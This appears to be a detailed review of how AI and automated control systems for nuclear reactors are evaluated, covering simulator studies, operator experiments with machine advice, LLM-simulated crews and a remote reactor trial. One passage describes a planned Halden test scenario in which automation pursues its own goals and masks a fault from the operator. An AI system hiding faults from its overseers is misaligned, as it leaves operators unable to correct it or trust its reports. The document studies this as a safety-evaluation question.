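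The discrepancy checker would have called for a shutdown in three of the 46 cases, all with a complete and very rapid loss of torque. It allowed an error of up to 10 percent of the starting fuel temperature, or about 61°C. If NAMAC predicted 650°C and the fuel was at 700°C, the temperature check would pass even though the fuel was over its limit. In the main demonstration, the checker made its first comparison 90 seconds after the fault began. In the 2020 test, the fuel temperature peaked well before that point when no corrective action was taken. A checker that protects a temperature limit needs a tolerance smaller than the remaining margin and has to act before that margin is gone.

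In a 2022 talk, Lin named ageing equipment and sequences of several actions as the next challenges for NAMAC. Including both would make the tests more like an operator's work, where one decision often limits the next.

### A task that procedures describe poorly

Many steps in a procedure have a clear trigger, such as connecting the generator once a synchronization light comes on. But when diluting the boron in the cooling water during start-up, the operator has to keep judging how much to dilute and when to stop. In *Autonomous Power-Increase Operation for a Small Modular Reactor Based on Task Analysis*, a paper for the PSAM18 conference on probabilistic safety assessment, Lee and Kim used reinforcement learning for this task and fixed if-then rules for the other steps.

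The researchers used a training simulator from the International Atomic Energy Agency that models a small pressurized water reactor. The learning program could lower the boron concentration by 5, 2 or 1 parts per million, or wait. It received rewards for approaching the target power and penalties for exceeding limits on reactivity and on how fast the power grew. It took about 1,000 practice attempts to settle on a policy. Its inputs included colour-coded images of recent trends in power, boron, reactivity and growth rate, so it could respond to the direction in which each quantity was changing as well as to its current value.

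In the full demonstration, the combined system took the reactor from zero to full power in about seven and three-quarter hours without breaking an operating limit. The growth rate stayed below half a decade per minute, the rate at which power increases tenfold in two minutes. Lee and Kim also report a correlation of 0.9978 between the reactor's power and their planned timeline. Any two curves that climb from zero to 100 percent over the same steps will correlate strongly, so this figure is weak evidence that the reactor followed the plan closely. At one step, the plan called for 15 percent power and the reactor was at 9.45 percent.

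The more interesting test compared three ways of diluting the boron to reach 8 percent power and stay there.

| Controller | Time to reach 8 percent | Behaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One if-then rule | 9,809 s | Overshot and did not settle |
| Reinforcement learning from raw readings | 12,161 s | Oscillated and did not settle |
| Reinforcement learning from trend images | 12,837 s | Stayed within a band of ±1 percent |

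Lee and Kim calculate that the rule's final deviation from the target was 27 times that of the best learning program. But as they describe it, the rule diluted the boron whenever reactivity fell below a threshold, regardless of the reactor's power. It had no instruction to stop at 8 percent, so its overshoot is weak evidence about fixed rules in general. They acknowledge that a larger set of rules might have settled. A fairer comparison could have used a rule with the same four actions that took large steps far from the target, smaller ones as the power approached 8 percent, and none once it reached that level. An engineer could write such a rule in a few lines and check every case.

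The comparison between the two learning programs is more informative, since both pursued the same goal in the same simulator. Lee and Kim attribute the better result to the trend images. That is plausible, but they report only one run of each program, and reinforcement learning can produce quite different policies when the same training starts from different random numbers. Several training runs of each design would show whether the images caused the better result.

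Lee and Kim also fed a periodically stuck reactivity signal to the best program and to the if-then rule. The program responded a little late but otherwise behaved much as before, while the rule went badly off course. This is useful evidence that the program can tolerate a bad reading, although it had three other signals to fall back on and the rule had none. Lee and Kim acknowledge that they tested only one fault on one simulator and that the learned policy has no formal safety guarantee.

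### A language model that moves control rods

Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, ran far more tests on a much simpler task. They trained a small language model with 360 million weights to write control-rod commands as text. The model received a target power and produced six numbers that set the position, timing and speed of two groups of rods. The KOMODO simulator then carried out the command and calculated the resulting power.

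In the first phase of training, the model learned what a valid command looks like, without any information about power. In the second, it learned to match commands to target powers. A model trained only on the second phase almost never produced a successful command. The researchers trained separate versions on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated examples and tested each in 2,000 new runs.

| Training examples | Final power within 1 percent of target | Within 5 percent | Within 10 percent |
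|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

More data clearly helped. The largest version moved only the second group of rods in 76 percent of runs, although such commands made up 30 percent of its training examples. Its commands often differed from the recorded ones but still reached the target, because several combinations of rod movements can produce the same power. Lee and colleagues therefore scored commands by the resulting power, not by how closely they matched the recorded ones.

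The model issued one command per run and received no feedback on its effect, although the paper describes the tests as closed-loop. An operator or an automatic controller would watch the power and correct the rods along the way. The target power was already set, which is usually the operator's decision, so the task is closer to the work of the automatic control system than to the operator's.

The comparison methods also had to choose a single command in advance, so neither was the kind of feedback controller that reactors use. A rule that moved the rods in proportion to the requested change succeeded in 40.7 percent of runs, and a version with six settings for different sizes of change succeeded in 75.8 percent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan comparisons with stronger methods.

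A lookup table, an even simpler method, might have beaten all of them. Every run began with the same rod positions and reactor state, so essentially only the requested power varied. The tests covered changes of up to 50 percent, and 1,000 examples spread evenly from −50 to +50 percent would be only 0.1 percentage points apart. A program could find the stored example with the closest final power, repeat its command and probably land within 1 percent of the target almost every time. The language model needed 100,000 examples to do this in 92 percent of runs. Unless the model beats a lookup table, its score is weak evidence that it has learned how a reactor behaves.

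The largest version succeeded in every run with a requested change above 10 percent, but in only 86 percent of those with smaller changes. Some of the successes with smaller changes may also have been easy, because if the requested change was 3 percent, the final power would be within 5 percent of the target even if the rods never moved. For small changes, a tester should use a narrower tolerance or report how often doing nothing would have passed.

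### The limits of one simulator

The studies differ greatly in the number of runs, but that number is a poor guide to how much each one establishes.

| Study | Task and simulator | Test runs | Comparison | Sensor errors | Main failure or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, first NAMAC | Respond to a failing pump, GOTHIC model of Experimental Breeder Reactor II | One detailed case, plus faster and slower failures | No action | One failed sensor, tested on the diagnosis twin alone | Predicted safe temperatures in some fast failures that were unsafe |
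| Lin and colleagues, second NAMAC | Same task, improved GOTHIC model | One detailed case, plus 46 failures | Earlier NAMAC | 0.1 percent noise, tested on the diagnosis twin alone | Large errors after complete, rapid loss of torque |
| Lee and Kim | Start-up with boron dilution, IAEA training simulator | One full start-up and one dilution run per controller | One if-then rule and a second learning program | One stuck signal | No repeated runs |
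| Lee and colleagues | Change power with one rod command, KOMODO | 2,000 per model | Two proportional rules | None | Missed the 5 percent tolerance in 53 runs |

None of the comparisons included human operators. Testing licensed crews on the same pump failures would have shown whether NAMAC's advice was better than what people already do, or only faster. Lee and Kim suggest that their program tapers the dilution much as an experienced operator would, but they did not record any operators doing it.

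The most serious weakness is that all the main results come from the simulator that produced the training data. Lin and colleagues did this deliberately, so that any errors would come from their neural networks and not from differences between two simulators. This is reasonable for a first test, but any mistake in the simulator will also be in the software, and the test cannot reveal it. If the simulator underestimated the fuel temperature by 25°C after a pump failure, NAMAC would learn the same error and still pass. On the real reactor, that error would be larger than the first version's 20.9°C margin.

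NAMAC's history includes a likely example. The first version set the pump speeds directly, ignoring the pumps' inertia. The improved simulator modelled torque, and it showed highly irregular behaviour when the two pumps' torques differed by more than 500 newton-metres, including sodium flowing backwards through the weaker pump. The first version's advice had left one pump slowing to half speed and the other at 150 percent, a large mismatch of this kind.

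Comparing the simulator with measurements from the real reactor reduces this risk. Researchers had compared the GOTHIC model with two tests from 1984 and 1986 in which both pumps stopped. NAMAC, however, dealt with the failure of one pump while the other sped up. The pumps then affect each other in ways that the earlier tests could not show, so a good match with those tests does not guarantee that the model is accurate in this situation.

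An easier check is to train the software on one simulator and test it on another built by a different team. Lee and colleagues used a second, simpler simulator called PyRK and report a success rate above 94 percent on it. But they adapted their model to PyRK with the same two-phase training, so the result shows that the training method carries over. It would be more informative to test a model on the second simulator after training it only on the first. If the two simulators disagree about an event, engineers need measurements of that event to determine which is right.

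The unseen events in these studies were also similar to the training events. NAMAC was tested on pumps that failed faster or further than in training, but the failing equipment was always a pump. No test included a leak, a fire or a false pump alarm. The temperature range was narrow too. In the main database for the second version, the fuel never rose above about 650°C, so none of the 5,000 events reached the 685°C limit. Software trained only on such events has to extrapolate to predict that the limit will be exceeded. The weakest response in that database left the healthy pump at its normal torque, which suggests that staying below the limit was not very difficult.

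Finally, an average can hide the worst run. Lee and colleagues give their best model's mean error as 0.61 percent and its worst as under 2 percent. The second figure cannot be right, because 53 of the 2,000 runs missed the target by more than 5 percent. All 2,000 runs were within 10 percent, so the worst error must lie between 5 and 10 percent. How much a power error of that size would matter in a real plant depends on how close the reactor already was to a limit.

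Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find the worst run. A tester can instead start from the worst case so far, change the fault slightly, keep the change if the result is worse, and repeat. For NAMAC, this search would soon concentrate on sudden, complete pump failures and could then add a noisy outlet temperature, a combination the published tests did not include. The rod commands would hardly need such a search, because testing every change from −50 to +50 percent in steps of 0.1 takes 1,001 runs, about half as many as Lee and colleagues used for each model.

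## Experiments with operators who receive machine advice

Control room operators can accept, question or ignore advice from decision software. Engineers at Toshiba in Japan tested a system that gives such advice with experienced operating crews in 1991 and 1992. *An intelligent man-machine system for future nuclear power plants* (Takizawa, Hattori and colleagues, 1994) describes a console that combined three functions. An advisor, based on a model of human thinking, helped crews with decisions that required them to reason from how the plant works. An automatic controller carried out sequences of operations. An "ecological" display showed physical relationships, such as the balance between water flowing in and steam flowing out, as well as separate readings. Takizawa and colleagues concluded that the functions were useful and that their design approach was valid.

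Because all three functions were in one console, a good result does not show which of them helped. Suppose crews at the new console handled a pump failure a minute faster than crews at a conventional one. The advisor might have shortened the diagnosis, the controller might have saved time on the valves, or the display might have made the failure obvious before anyone read the advice. One function could even have slowed the crews while the other two more than made up the lost time.

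To separate the effects, researchers would have to switch each function on and off independently, which gives 2³ = 8 versions of the console. A smaller design would test only the complete console and three versions that each lack one function. This would show what each function adds to the other two, but not what each does alone. That omission matters if, for example, the advisor helps only when the automatic controller leaves the crew enough time to check the advice.

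### Idaho's Computerized Operator Support System

Idaho National Laboratory designed its Computerized Operator Support System for faults that operators could correct without a trip if they diagnosed them quickly enough. A small leak is a typical case. According to *Computerized Operator Support Systems to Aid Decision Making in Nuclear Power Plants*, operators may not notice a small leak until a reading reaches a critical threshold, although earlier signs would have given them ample time to act.

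*A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2015) divides the response to a fault into detection, sensor validation, diagnosis, recommendation, monitoring and recovery. The prototype combines alarms, computerized procedures and a piping diagram that highlights the problem area. A recommender module suggests an action, which the operator can carry out with on-screen controls. The team installed the prototype in a section of a full-scope simulator's control boards. In both demonstration scenarios, reactor coolant leaked outside the containment from the system that adjusts the coolant's volume and chemistry. The crew would have to trip the reactor unless it dealt with the leak very quickly.

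The demonstrations showed that the parts could work together in a realistic control room, but they did not show that operators made better decisions with them. The original prototype only simulated the connections to the sensor validation and diagnosis modules, and the team left full integration to the next version. As of 2015, the team had not yet done a comprehensive evaluation with operators. It planned to assess the accuracy of the diagnoses and the operators' trust in the system, compliance with its advice, performance, and situation awareness. Some of the work with operators would use a microworld, a simplified simulation that is easier to run than a full control room.

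Compliance is the most important of these measures for safety, if testers report it separately for right and wrong advice, as in the earlier example with 200 decisions. In the leak scenarios, testers could have the software identify the wrong pipe as leaking, then record whether the crew isolates that pipe while coolant continues to escape from the real leak.

### The source of a reported 25 percent improvement

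Abnormal operating procedures cover disturbances that fall short of an emergency. A plant can have about a hundred of them, and one alarm may point to several. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes a frequently repeated result from a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which software that helps operators choose a procedure reduced errors and decision time by 25 percent each and raised accuracy by 18 percent.

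The work began as a master's thesis by 謝 (Hsieh, 2010) at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, *A Fault Diagnosis Support System for Identifying Abnormal Operating Procedures*. The thesis abstract gives about 25 percent for decision time and about 18 percent for accuracy. It also reports fewer wrong solutions and a lower mental workload, but without percentages, so the 25 percent cut in errors comes only from the later account. The abstract calls the participants operators, but according to Abbas and colleagues, they were 32 graduate students who had backgrounds similar to those of new operators and had completed training and a qualification test.

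The improvement is also less impressive than the percentages suggest, because the students may still have chosen wrongly in almost a third of cases. This estimate assumes that each decision was simply right or wrong and that both percentages are relative changes, in which case accuracy must have risen from about 58 to 69 percent. The numbers would differ if one case could contain several errors. Following wrong suggestions may account for some of the remaining errors, but none of the figures shows how often students did so.

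### AI advice in a chemical control room

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The simulation had 80 alarms, including irrelevant ones, to reproduce the overload that operators face. In one scenario, the automatic control of a tank's pressure failed and participants had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, they had to switch to a backup nitrogen supply and reduce a pump's power while the backup slowly started. In the third, the fault could not be fixed from the control room, so participants had to keep the reactor from overheating until a field operator repaired the fault.

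The AI system estimated the probability of each fault and recommended the action with the highest expected value, much like the ranking by expected cost in the sagging pump example. A reinforcement learning program then worked out specific settings. Abbas and colleagues compared this advice with on-screen procedures that listed the steps for each alarm. They analysed data from 47 people, only some of whom had the AI system.

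Participants with the AI system performed better and reported a lower workload. The effect on situation awareness is less clear. Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract that awareness increased, but warn in their introduction that it may have fallen and that people may rely too much on the system. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also describe a trade-off between performance and awareness.

The choice of measure might explain the disagreement. The team had people rate their own awareness and also answer questions about the plant as they worked. Someone with good advice may feel well informed and still be unable to say whether the pressure is rising. The answers are better evidence than the ratings for a reactor crew that may have to take over from the software.

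The researchers also used a statistical model to predict, from process data and participants' actions, whether a person would handle a fault successfully, and reported an accuracy of 95.8 percent. Software could use such predictions to offer more help to someone who is struggling. But if most participants succeeded, a model that always predicts success would also be highly accurate, so the researchers' model should be compared with that baseline and tested on new participants.

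Operators in both chemical and nuclear plants face alarm overload and manual recovery, so the gains in performance and workload are relevant to reactors. The risk from bad advice is harder to judge from this experiment because all three scenarios involved faults in the plant, not in the AI system. The participants also came from diverse backgrounds and did not work as a licensed crew with reactor procedures.

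### When results from novices carry over

Researchers often recruit students because licensed operators are few and their time is expensive. The NRC programme that Watkins and colleagues describe examined whether using students instead is acceptable. It began with three large experiments on common control-room tasks, designed so that novices could take part. A fourth tested formerly licensed operators on both a full-scope simulator and a simpler digital one, and the NRC reports that its results supported the earlier findings.

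That is encouraging for tasks that depend mainly on perception and following instructions, such as finding a gauge, noticing a change or operating a control when told to. But a researcher acted as the senior operator and so made many of the judgements that decision software is supposed to support. In the Salem example, a novice could confirm that two flow readings are below 90 percent, but would need to know the 39 percent condition to reject the advice to wait for an automatic trip.

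Novices are therefore likely to miss errors that a licensed operator would recognize, but their results are not a safe upper limit on how often licensed operators would accept bad advice. An operator who has worked for years with reliable automation may trust machines more than a student does and check them less. Only a test with licensed operators can show which effect is larger.

Watkins and colleagues also compared two ways of sharing emergency procedures with automation, an approval arrangement and a veto arrangement. Participants acted as reactor operators in three-person crews. The veto arrangement produced faster responses on some tasks but did not consistently reduce workload. In some scenarios it increased workload and time pressure, especially on simpler tasks.

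This is probably because an operator with a veto must check each action before the automation carries it out, which for a simple task may take as much effort as doing the task. Designers should therefore not assume that giving software more authority will free the crew to think about the wider problem.

Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two arrangements. But participants' general attitude to automation, which the researchers measured beforehand, predicted how they used and judged it. A test with a few similar crews could miss the people most likely to accept bad advice, such as those who expect automation to be perfect.

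### Awareness and workload in licensed crews

Psychologists have long suspected that automation makes people less prepared to take over when it fails. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found evidence that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but leaves people less aware of the situation and makes them perform worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that few of those experiments studied professionals in realistic settings. Balfe and colleagues later confirmed some of the laboratory findings in *Impact of Automation*, using expert participants and a complex simulation.

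Experiments by the Halden project mostly did not find the expected drawbacks of automation. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four studies of automation in nuclear simulators. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 percent power while operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched performance scores, video, simulator logs and interviews for moments when operators had lost track of the plant. They judged that operators had kept track in 127 cases and had probably lost track in 17. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that performance had not dropped as expected, even though the operators had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant.

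Two experiments from 2002 tested automated procedures more directly. In the first, at the French utility EDF, automation made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. This is weak evidence that automation has no effect on them, because the published statistics are consistent with only six people working under three conditions, and participants did not have to use the automated procedures. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe the participants inconsistently, as mostly engineers who worked alone on one slide and as licensed operators in a later table.

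The other 2002 experiment used licensed crews at Halden and compared manual procedures with three degrees of automation. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) is also about this experiment.

| Measure | Result with more automation |
|---|---|
| Handling of a plant failure | No clear change |
| Workload | No clear change |
| Situation awareness | Increased |
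| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems | More problems |

The increase in situation awareness contradicts the lumberjack effect but is less certain than the published effect size suggests. The 2018 slides give F(3,63) = 2.68 and an effect size of 0.30. A common measure of effect size, partial eta squared, is the share of the remaining variation that the experimental condition accounts for:

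η² = 3F / (3F + 63).

This formula reproduces the effect size of 0.20 on the slides for the operators' out-of-the-loop ratings. For situation awareness it gives 0.11, not 0.30, with a p-value of about 0.054, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. The statistical evidence for the problems operators reported is therefore stronger than the evidence for the apparent gain in awareness.

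Wickens and colleagues also object to how the experiment measured awareness. It asked operators which plant measurements were important. This tests their knowledge of the system, but not whether they know the current values. An operator can know that a valve matters and be wrong about whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that the measure had detected differences between scenarios in other Halden experiments. That shows the measure is sensitive to something, but not that it measures the awareness a crew needs when it takes over.

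The experiment was also small. Wickens and colleagues report that it had eight crews per condition and question its statistical power. With eight crews, a comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences across crews. The experiment could easily miss a smaller effect that might still matter at a plant.

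Their most important objection is that the automated procedures never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, and the software helped crews deal with it. The result is good evidence that licensed crews can work with reliable automation without an obvious loss of performance, but it does not show what they would do if the software recommended the wrong step.

### Experiments that give wrong advice

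The most direct evidence on that question comes from aviation. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Some pilots had a display that showed where the ice was, some had one that told them what to do, and some had neither. Accurate information improved performance, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no display. The harm was greater with the display that gave commands. Jamieson and Skraaning include this experiment in their comparison of studies with professionals, so the lack of a performance loss at Halden does not show that expertise protects people from bad advice.

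A similar experiment for reactors would give some crews correct advice, some crews wrong advice and some none, all during the same fault. Suppose 25 percent of crews choose wrongly without advice, 5 percent with correct advice and 55 percent with wrong advice. Correct advice prevents 20 errors per 100 crews and wrong advice causes 30. If q is the share of advice that is correct, the average benefit is

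20q − 30(1 − q),

which is positive only when q is above 60 percent. This assumes that the software is equally likely to be wrong in easy and hard cases. If it tends to fail in cases that also confuse operators, crews will catch fewer of its errors and it will need to be right more often. The calculation also counts all errors equally.

Wrong advice has to be rare in such a test. A crew that receives bad recommendations in half the scenarios will soon distrust the software and become more cautious than operators would be in normal service. The crew's response to the first wrong recommendation after a run of good ones is therefore the most informative. That recommendation should be plausible and contain the kind of error the software actually makes.

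Halden has begun to study failures of the automation itself. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, lists misleading support to operators among the ways people and automation can fail together. He describes planned experiments in which single operators use a simulator of a small modular reactor. In an example scenario, the automation lacks information about a fault, continues to work toward its own goals, and masks the fault from the operator. Testing operators individually lets researchers study more of them, but leaves out the colleague who might question the advice.

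Explanations are a common proposal for reducing automation bias, but they could also increase it by making wrong advice more persuasive. Researchers could test this by giving crews the same wrong recommendation alone, with a written reason, or with independent evidence. For the sagging pump, the written reason might be that outlet pressure is falling, which only repeats the reading that caused the software's error. The independent evidence would be that flow and motor current are normal. An explanation is useful for safety if crews reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more correct advice, whether or not operators say they found it helpful.

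Abbas and colleagues also compared participants who consulted the AI system, the on-screen procedures or both. Participants chose their own sources, so those who used both may have been more careful from the start. To find out whether checking a second source helps, researchers would have to require randomly chosen participants to do it.

### Replacing operators with computer models

Two projects at Tsinghua University in Beijing use computer models to predict how operators would behave. One is *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a support system that estimates the risk of human error and adjusts its own authority accordingly. One program diagnoses the event from plant data, and another finds the procedure, screens and buttons that the operator will need. A model of human thinking called ACT-R then simulates how long a person would take to read, remember and act, and a language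 model estimates the effect of conditions such as complexity and stress. If the combined risk is high, the system can only suggest an action, which the operator has to approve.

The prediction of late responses shows how much depends on the simulated person. NuHF-Claw assumes that the time an operator needs follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of slow responses:

P(late) = 1 − Φ(ln(A/m)/0.28),

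where A is the time available, m is the median time needed and Φ is the standard normal distribution. With 90 seconds available and a median of 60, the chance of being late is about 7 percent. If the true median is 75 seconds, it is about 26 percent. An error of 15 seconds in the simulated operator would therefore hide most of the risk.

Xiao and colleagues compared the predicted times with the cursor movements of graduate students who followed shutdown procedures on a simulator of the HTR-PM600, a gas-cooled reactor. They report close agreement but are inconsistent about the number of students. They first say they recruited three, who each worked for 20 to 40 minutes and so could have produced at most two hours of data, but later refer to six participants and about three hours. The students also used a verification card that eliminated skipped steps, so the data don't include this common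 type of error.

The experiment did not compare students with and without NuHF-Claw's advice. It therefore provides some evidence of how long students take to follow a procedure, but not of whether the system improves decisions or how often licensed operators would accept its mistakes.

The design also has a weakness, because the safety gate estimates how likely the operator is to make an error but does not check whether the software's diagnosis is right. If the software chose a wrong procedure with short, simple steps, the simulated operator would complete them quickly, and the gate could report a low risk for an action the plant did not need. Requiring approval would help only if a real operator noticed the mistake.

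In *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026), Xiao, Tong and colleagues replaced whole control-room crews with a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which played three people at Three Mile Island and three at Chernobyl. Each agent had a role, a rank and typical behaviour under stress, such as deferring to a superior. The program fed them events from the historical timeline, and another language model scored the resulting conversations.

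A run passed if its scores matched the historical record on several measures at once. For Three Mile Island, 10 of 23 usable runs passed (43.5 percent), and for Chernobyl, 10 of 19 did (52.6 percent). The pass rate for Three Mile Island falls to 33 percent if it includes the seven runs for which the scoring program produced no usable results. All the failed runs missed the target for the share of incorrect procedural decisions, a score that ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Xiao and colleagues blame the scoring more than the simulated behaviour. Even if they are right, the measure is too unstable to use in a risk calculation.

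The closest match was the time the Three Mile Island crew took to reach the right diagnosis, which averaged 134.8 minutes in the runs that passed, compared with 138 in the accident. But much of this agreement was built into the simulation. A hidden moderator, also a language model, corrected agents that departed from the historical record, including those that began to recover too early. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that without it, the agents would have changed their diagnosis sooner than the real crew did. The simulation also advanced in steps of about ten minutes, and every usable run gave a delay between 130 and 140 minutes.

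The moderator could not help predict how a crew will respond to new decision software, because it would have no historical record to follow. Without the moderator, the agents might reject bad advice more readily than people do, just as they recognized the accident too soon. Such models can still suggest which scenarios to prioritize when time with licensed crews is scarce. To test the models' predictions, researchers should record them in advance, including the share of crews expected to accept each wrong recommendation, and then run the same scenarios with licensed crews whose behaviour the modellers have not seen.

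## Trials on working reactors and experience in power plants

Sensor readings in a simulator are exact unless somebody programs in an error, but at a working reactor the equipment itself produces errors, which designers don't always expect. PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, used to shut down unnecessarily from time to time. According to Curtiss-Wright's *Digital Control System Purdue University*, a supplier's account of the reactor's conversion to digital controls, noise spikes in the old start-up instruments caused false signals in the meter that shows how fast the power is changing.

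*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes newer equipment at the same reactor, an experimental rod whose position was measured by ultrasound. The readings were noisy, and the sensor sometimes picked up reflections from nearby objects. The team repositioned the sensor and its target and smoothed the signal with a moving average. Smoothing adds a delay, however, and an average of the last five readings, taken once a second, lags about two seconds behind a steadily moving rod.

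Tests on a real reactor can also reveal errors that software acquires from its simulator. Purdue's digital twin includes a neural network that predicts the neutron flux, a measure of how intensely neutrons stream through each part of the core. On average, the network's predictions differed by 3.62 percent from those of the simulator that had supplied its training data. The researchers also compared the network with measurements they had made earlier to check the simulator, by irradiating more than 60 gold foils at the edge of the core and calculating the flux from each foil's radioactivity. At the foils, the network was off by 17.81 percent and the simulator by 6.75 percent, errors that could not have been measured inside the simulator. The network's error rose from 3.62 percent partly because flux is low at some of these positions, where a small absolute error is a large percentage, but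 the network was still much less accurate than the simulator at the same foils.

Actuators wear out, too. A controller that sends a command every second can move a control rod 3,600 times in an hour, and a simulation will not show the resulting wear unless it models the rod's motor and bearings. Working reactors also have operating rules. In the United States, a licensed operator must be at the controls whenever a reactor is running, and nobody may operate equipment other than the controls that could affect its power without that operator's knowledge and consent.

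### The remote trial at PUR-1

PUR-1 dates from 1962, and in 2019 it became the first US reactor with fully digital controls licensed by the NRC. POWER Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets ‘Unprecedented’ NRC License* gives its thermal power as 12 kilowatts and its usual operating power as 1 kilowatt. A large power reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat, about three million times as much as PUR-1 at 1 kilowatt.

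The main account of the trial is Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). Researchers from the laboratory, Purdue and the University of Illinois linked computers in Idaho, the PUR-1 reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. From Idaho Falls, they adjusted the reactor's power by calculating movements for an auxiliary rod and sending the instructions to PUR-1. Nobody on site moved a control rod by hand during the demonstration.

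The auxiliary rod that Theos and colleagues describe is separate from the three rods that normally control the reactor. It consists of indium foils in a sealed plastic container at the end of an aluminium extension, and a linear actuator moves it in the reactor pool. Moving it slightly changes reactivity, which the reactor's own neutron detectors pick up. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a data diode, which lets information travel in only one direction. The twin can send commands to the auxiliary rod's separate controller but not to the three ordinary rods.

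This design limits what a bad command could do, much like the isolation amplifiers on a power plant's protection channels. To calibrate the rod, the researchers moved it in small steps while an operator compensated with the reactor's own controls. The rod's effect became smaller and harder to measure at positions above 30 centimetres, so software that assumed the same effect per centimetre at every position would misjudge some of its moves.

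Idaho National Laboratory did not publish the power range of the remote trial, but it describes holding the reactor steady by reducing small fluctuations, which suggests a narrow range. Purdue's researchers report a separate experiment in which PUR-1 went from zero to 10 percent power, then to 65 percent and back to zero, and repeated the cycle. That experiment tested the twin's forecasts while the ordinary rods changed the power, so its range does not apply to the remote trial.

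The laboratory says that the reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout, but it does not say who could stop the auxiliary rod or on what grounds. Under the federal rule, a licensed operator at PUR-1 must have known about the movements and agreed to them, and that operator could have shut the reactor down. The laboratory also does not say whether the operator had a switch for the auxiliary rod alone, or what the rod would have done if the connection to Idaho had failed.

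### Which part was AI

The team first used a digital control loop, which is ordinary automation. The laboratory does not give its formula, but Theos and colleagues list a PID controller among the methods available for the auxiliary rod. A PID controller calculates its command from the gap e between the target power and the measured power:

command = Kₚe + Kᵢ∫e dt + K_d(de/dt).

The first term responds to the present gap, the second to a gap that has persisted, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. The controller does not learn; engineers choose the three constants.

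The team then added the AI part of the trial, a reinforcement learning model that ran in software simulating the reactor's physics. People had already decided that the power should stay steady, and the model had to choose rod movements that would keep it steady. This is a job for an automatic control system, whereas an operator would decide whether to hold the power steady at all.

Idaho National Laboratory has shown that a learned controller can operate on a real reactor over a long-distance connection. It has not published a comparison between the learning model and the control loop, so its account does not show whether the AI improved anything. A useful comparison would expose both to the same disturbances and report how far the power strayed from its target and how far the rod travelled. Both measures matter because a controller that halves the fluctuations might still be worse if it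 moves the rod ten times as much.

Purdue has a third method, model predictive control, which forecasts the effect of possible rod movements and picks the best sequence within limits on power, reactivity and the rate of power change. Those limits are explicit, so an engineer can inspect them. With reinforcement learning, an engineer would have to test whether the program had learned to stay within similar limits, or add separate rules to enforce them.

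### Delays, lost data and forecast errors

Purdue's researchers found that encrypting, sending and decrypting up to 2,000 signals over their own connection between reactor and twin took about 390 milliseconds on average. PUR-1 updates its data once a second, which left 610 milliseconds for calculation and display. The calculations of power and of the multiplication factor k stayed within this limit, but the three-dimensional picture of the neutron flux sometimes exceeded it, mainly because it took too long to draw. The laboratory has not published the delay for the longer route through Idaho and Virginia, and an average would not show how long the slowest messages took.

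When data stop arriving, the twin uses a Kalman filter to carry its estimate forward until measurements resume. It also raises an alarm if a new reading is too far from the filter's prediction. Theos and colleagues give the example of a threshold that 5 percent of healthy readings would exceed, which would produce 180 false alarms an hour at one reading per second. Their design allows an extra margin above the threshold and a count of alarms over time, which should help separate a persistent fault from a brief disturbance.

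Over the cycle from zero to 65 percent power and back, the twin's power predictions differed from the measurements by 9.2 percent on average, narrowly meeting the researchers' target of over 90 percent accuracy. The researchers attribute the remaining error mainly to inaccurate calibration of the control rods and to errors that passed from one model to the next. A 9 percent error may be acceptable in a display that helps an operator anticipate a trend, but it is far too large for trimming small fluctuations, so a controller doing that has to correct itself against measured power.

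The reactor's small size limits the trial in another way. In earlier experiments at PUR-1, water near the surface of the pool warmed by only about 0.2°C per hour. Natural circulation cools the core, so there are no coolant pumps that could fail, and even if decay heat were 7 percent of a 1-kilowatt output, it would be only 70 watts. A trial there can test noise, delays and rod control, but hardly any of the cooling decisions that make the hours after a shutdown difficult at a power plant.

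### What the press got wrong

Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) closely follows the laboratory's account but describes a learning model that itself simulates the reactor's physics, whereas the laboratory says the model ran in simulation software. The difference affects what the trial tested, because a simulation predicts the reactor's behavior and a reinforcement learning program chooses how to respond to it.

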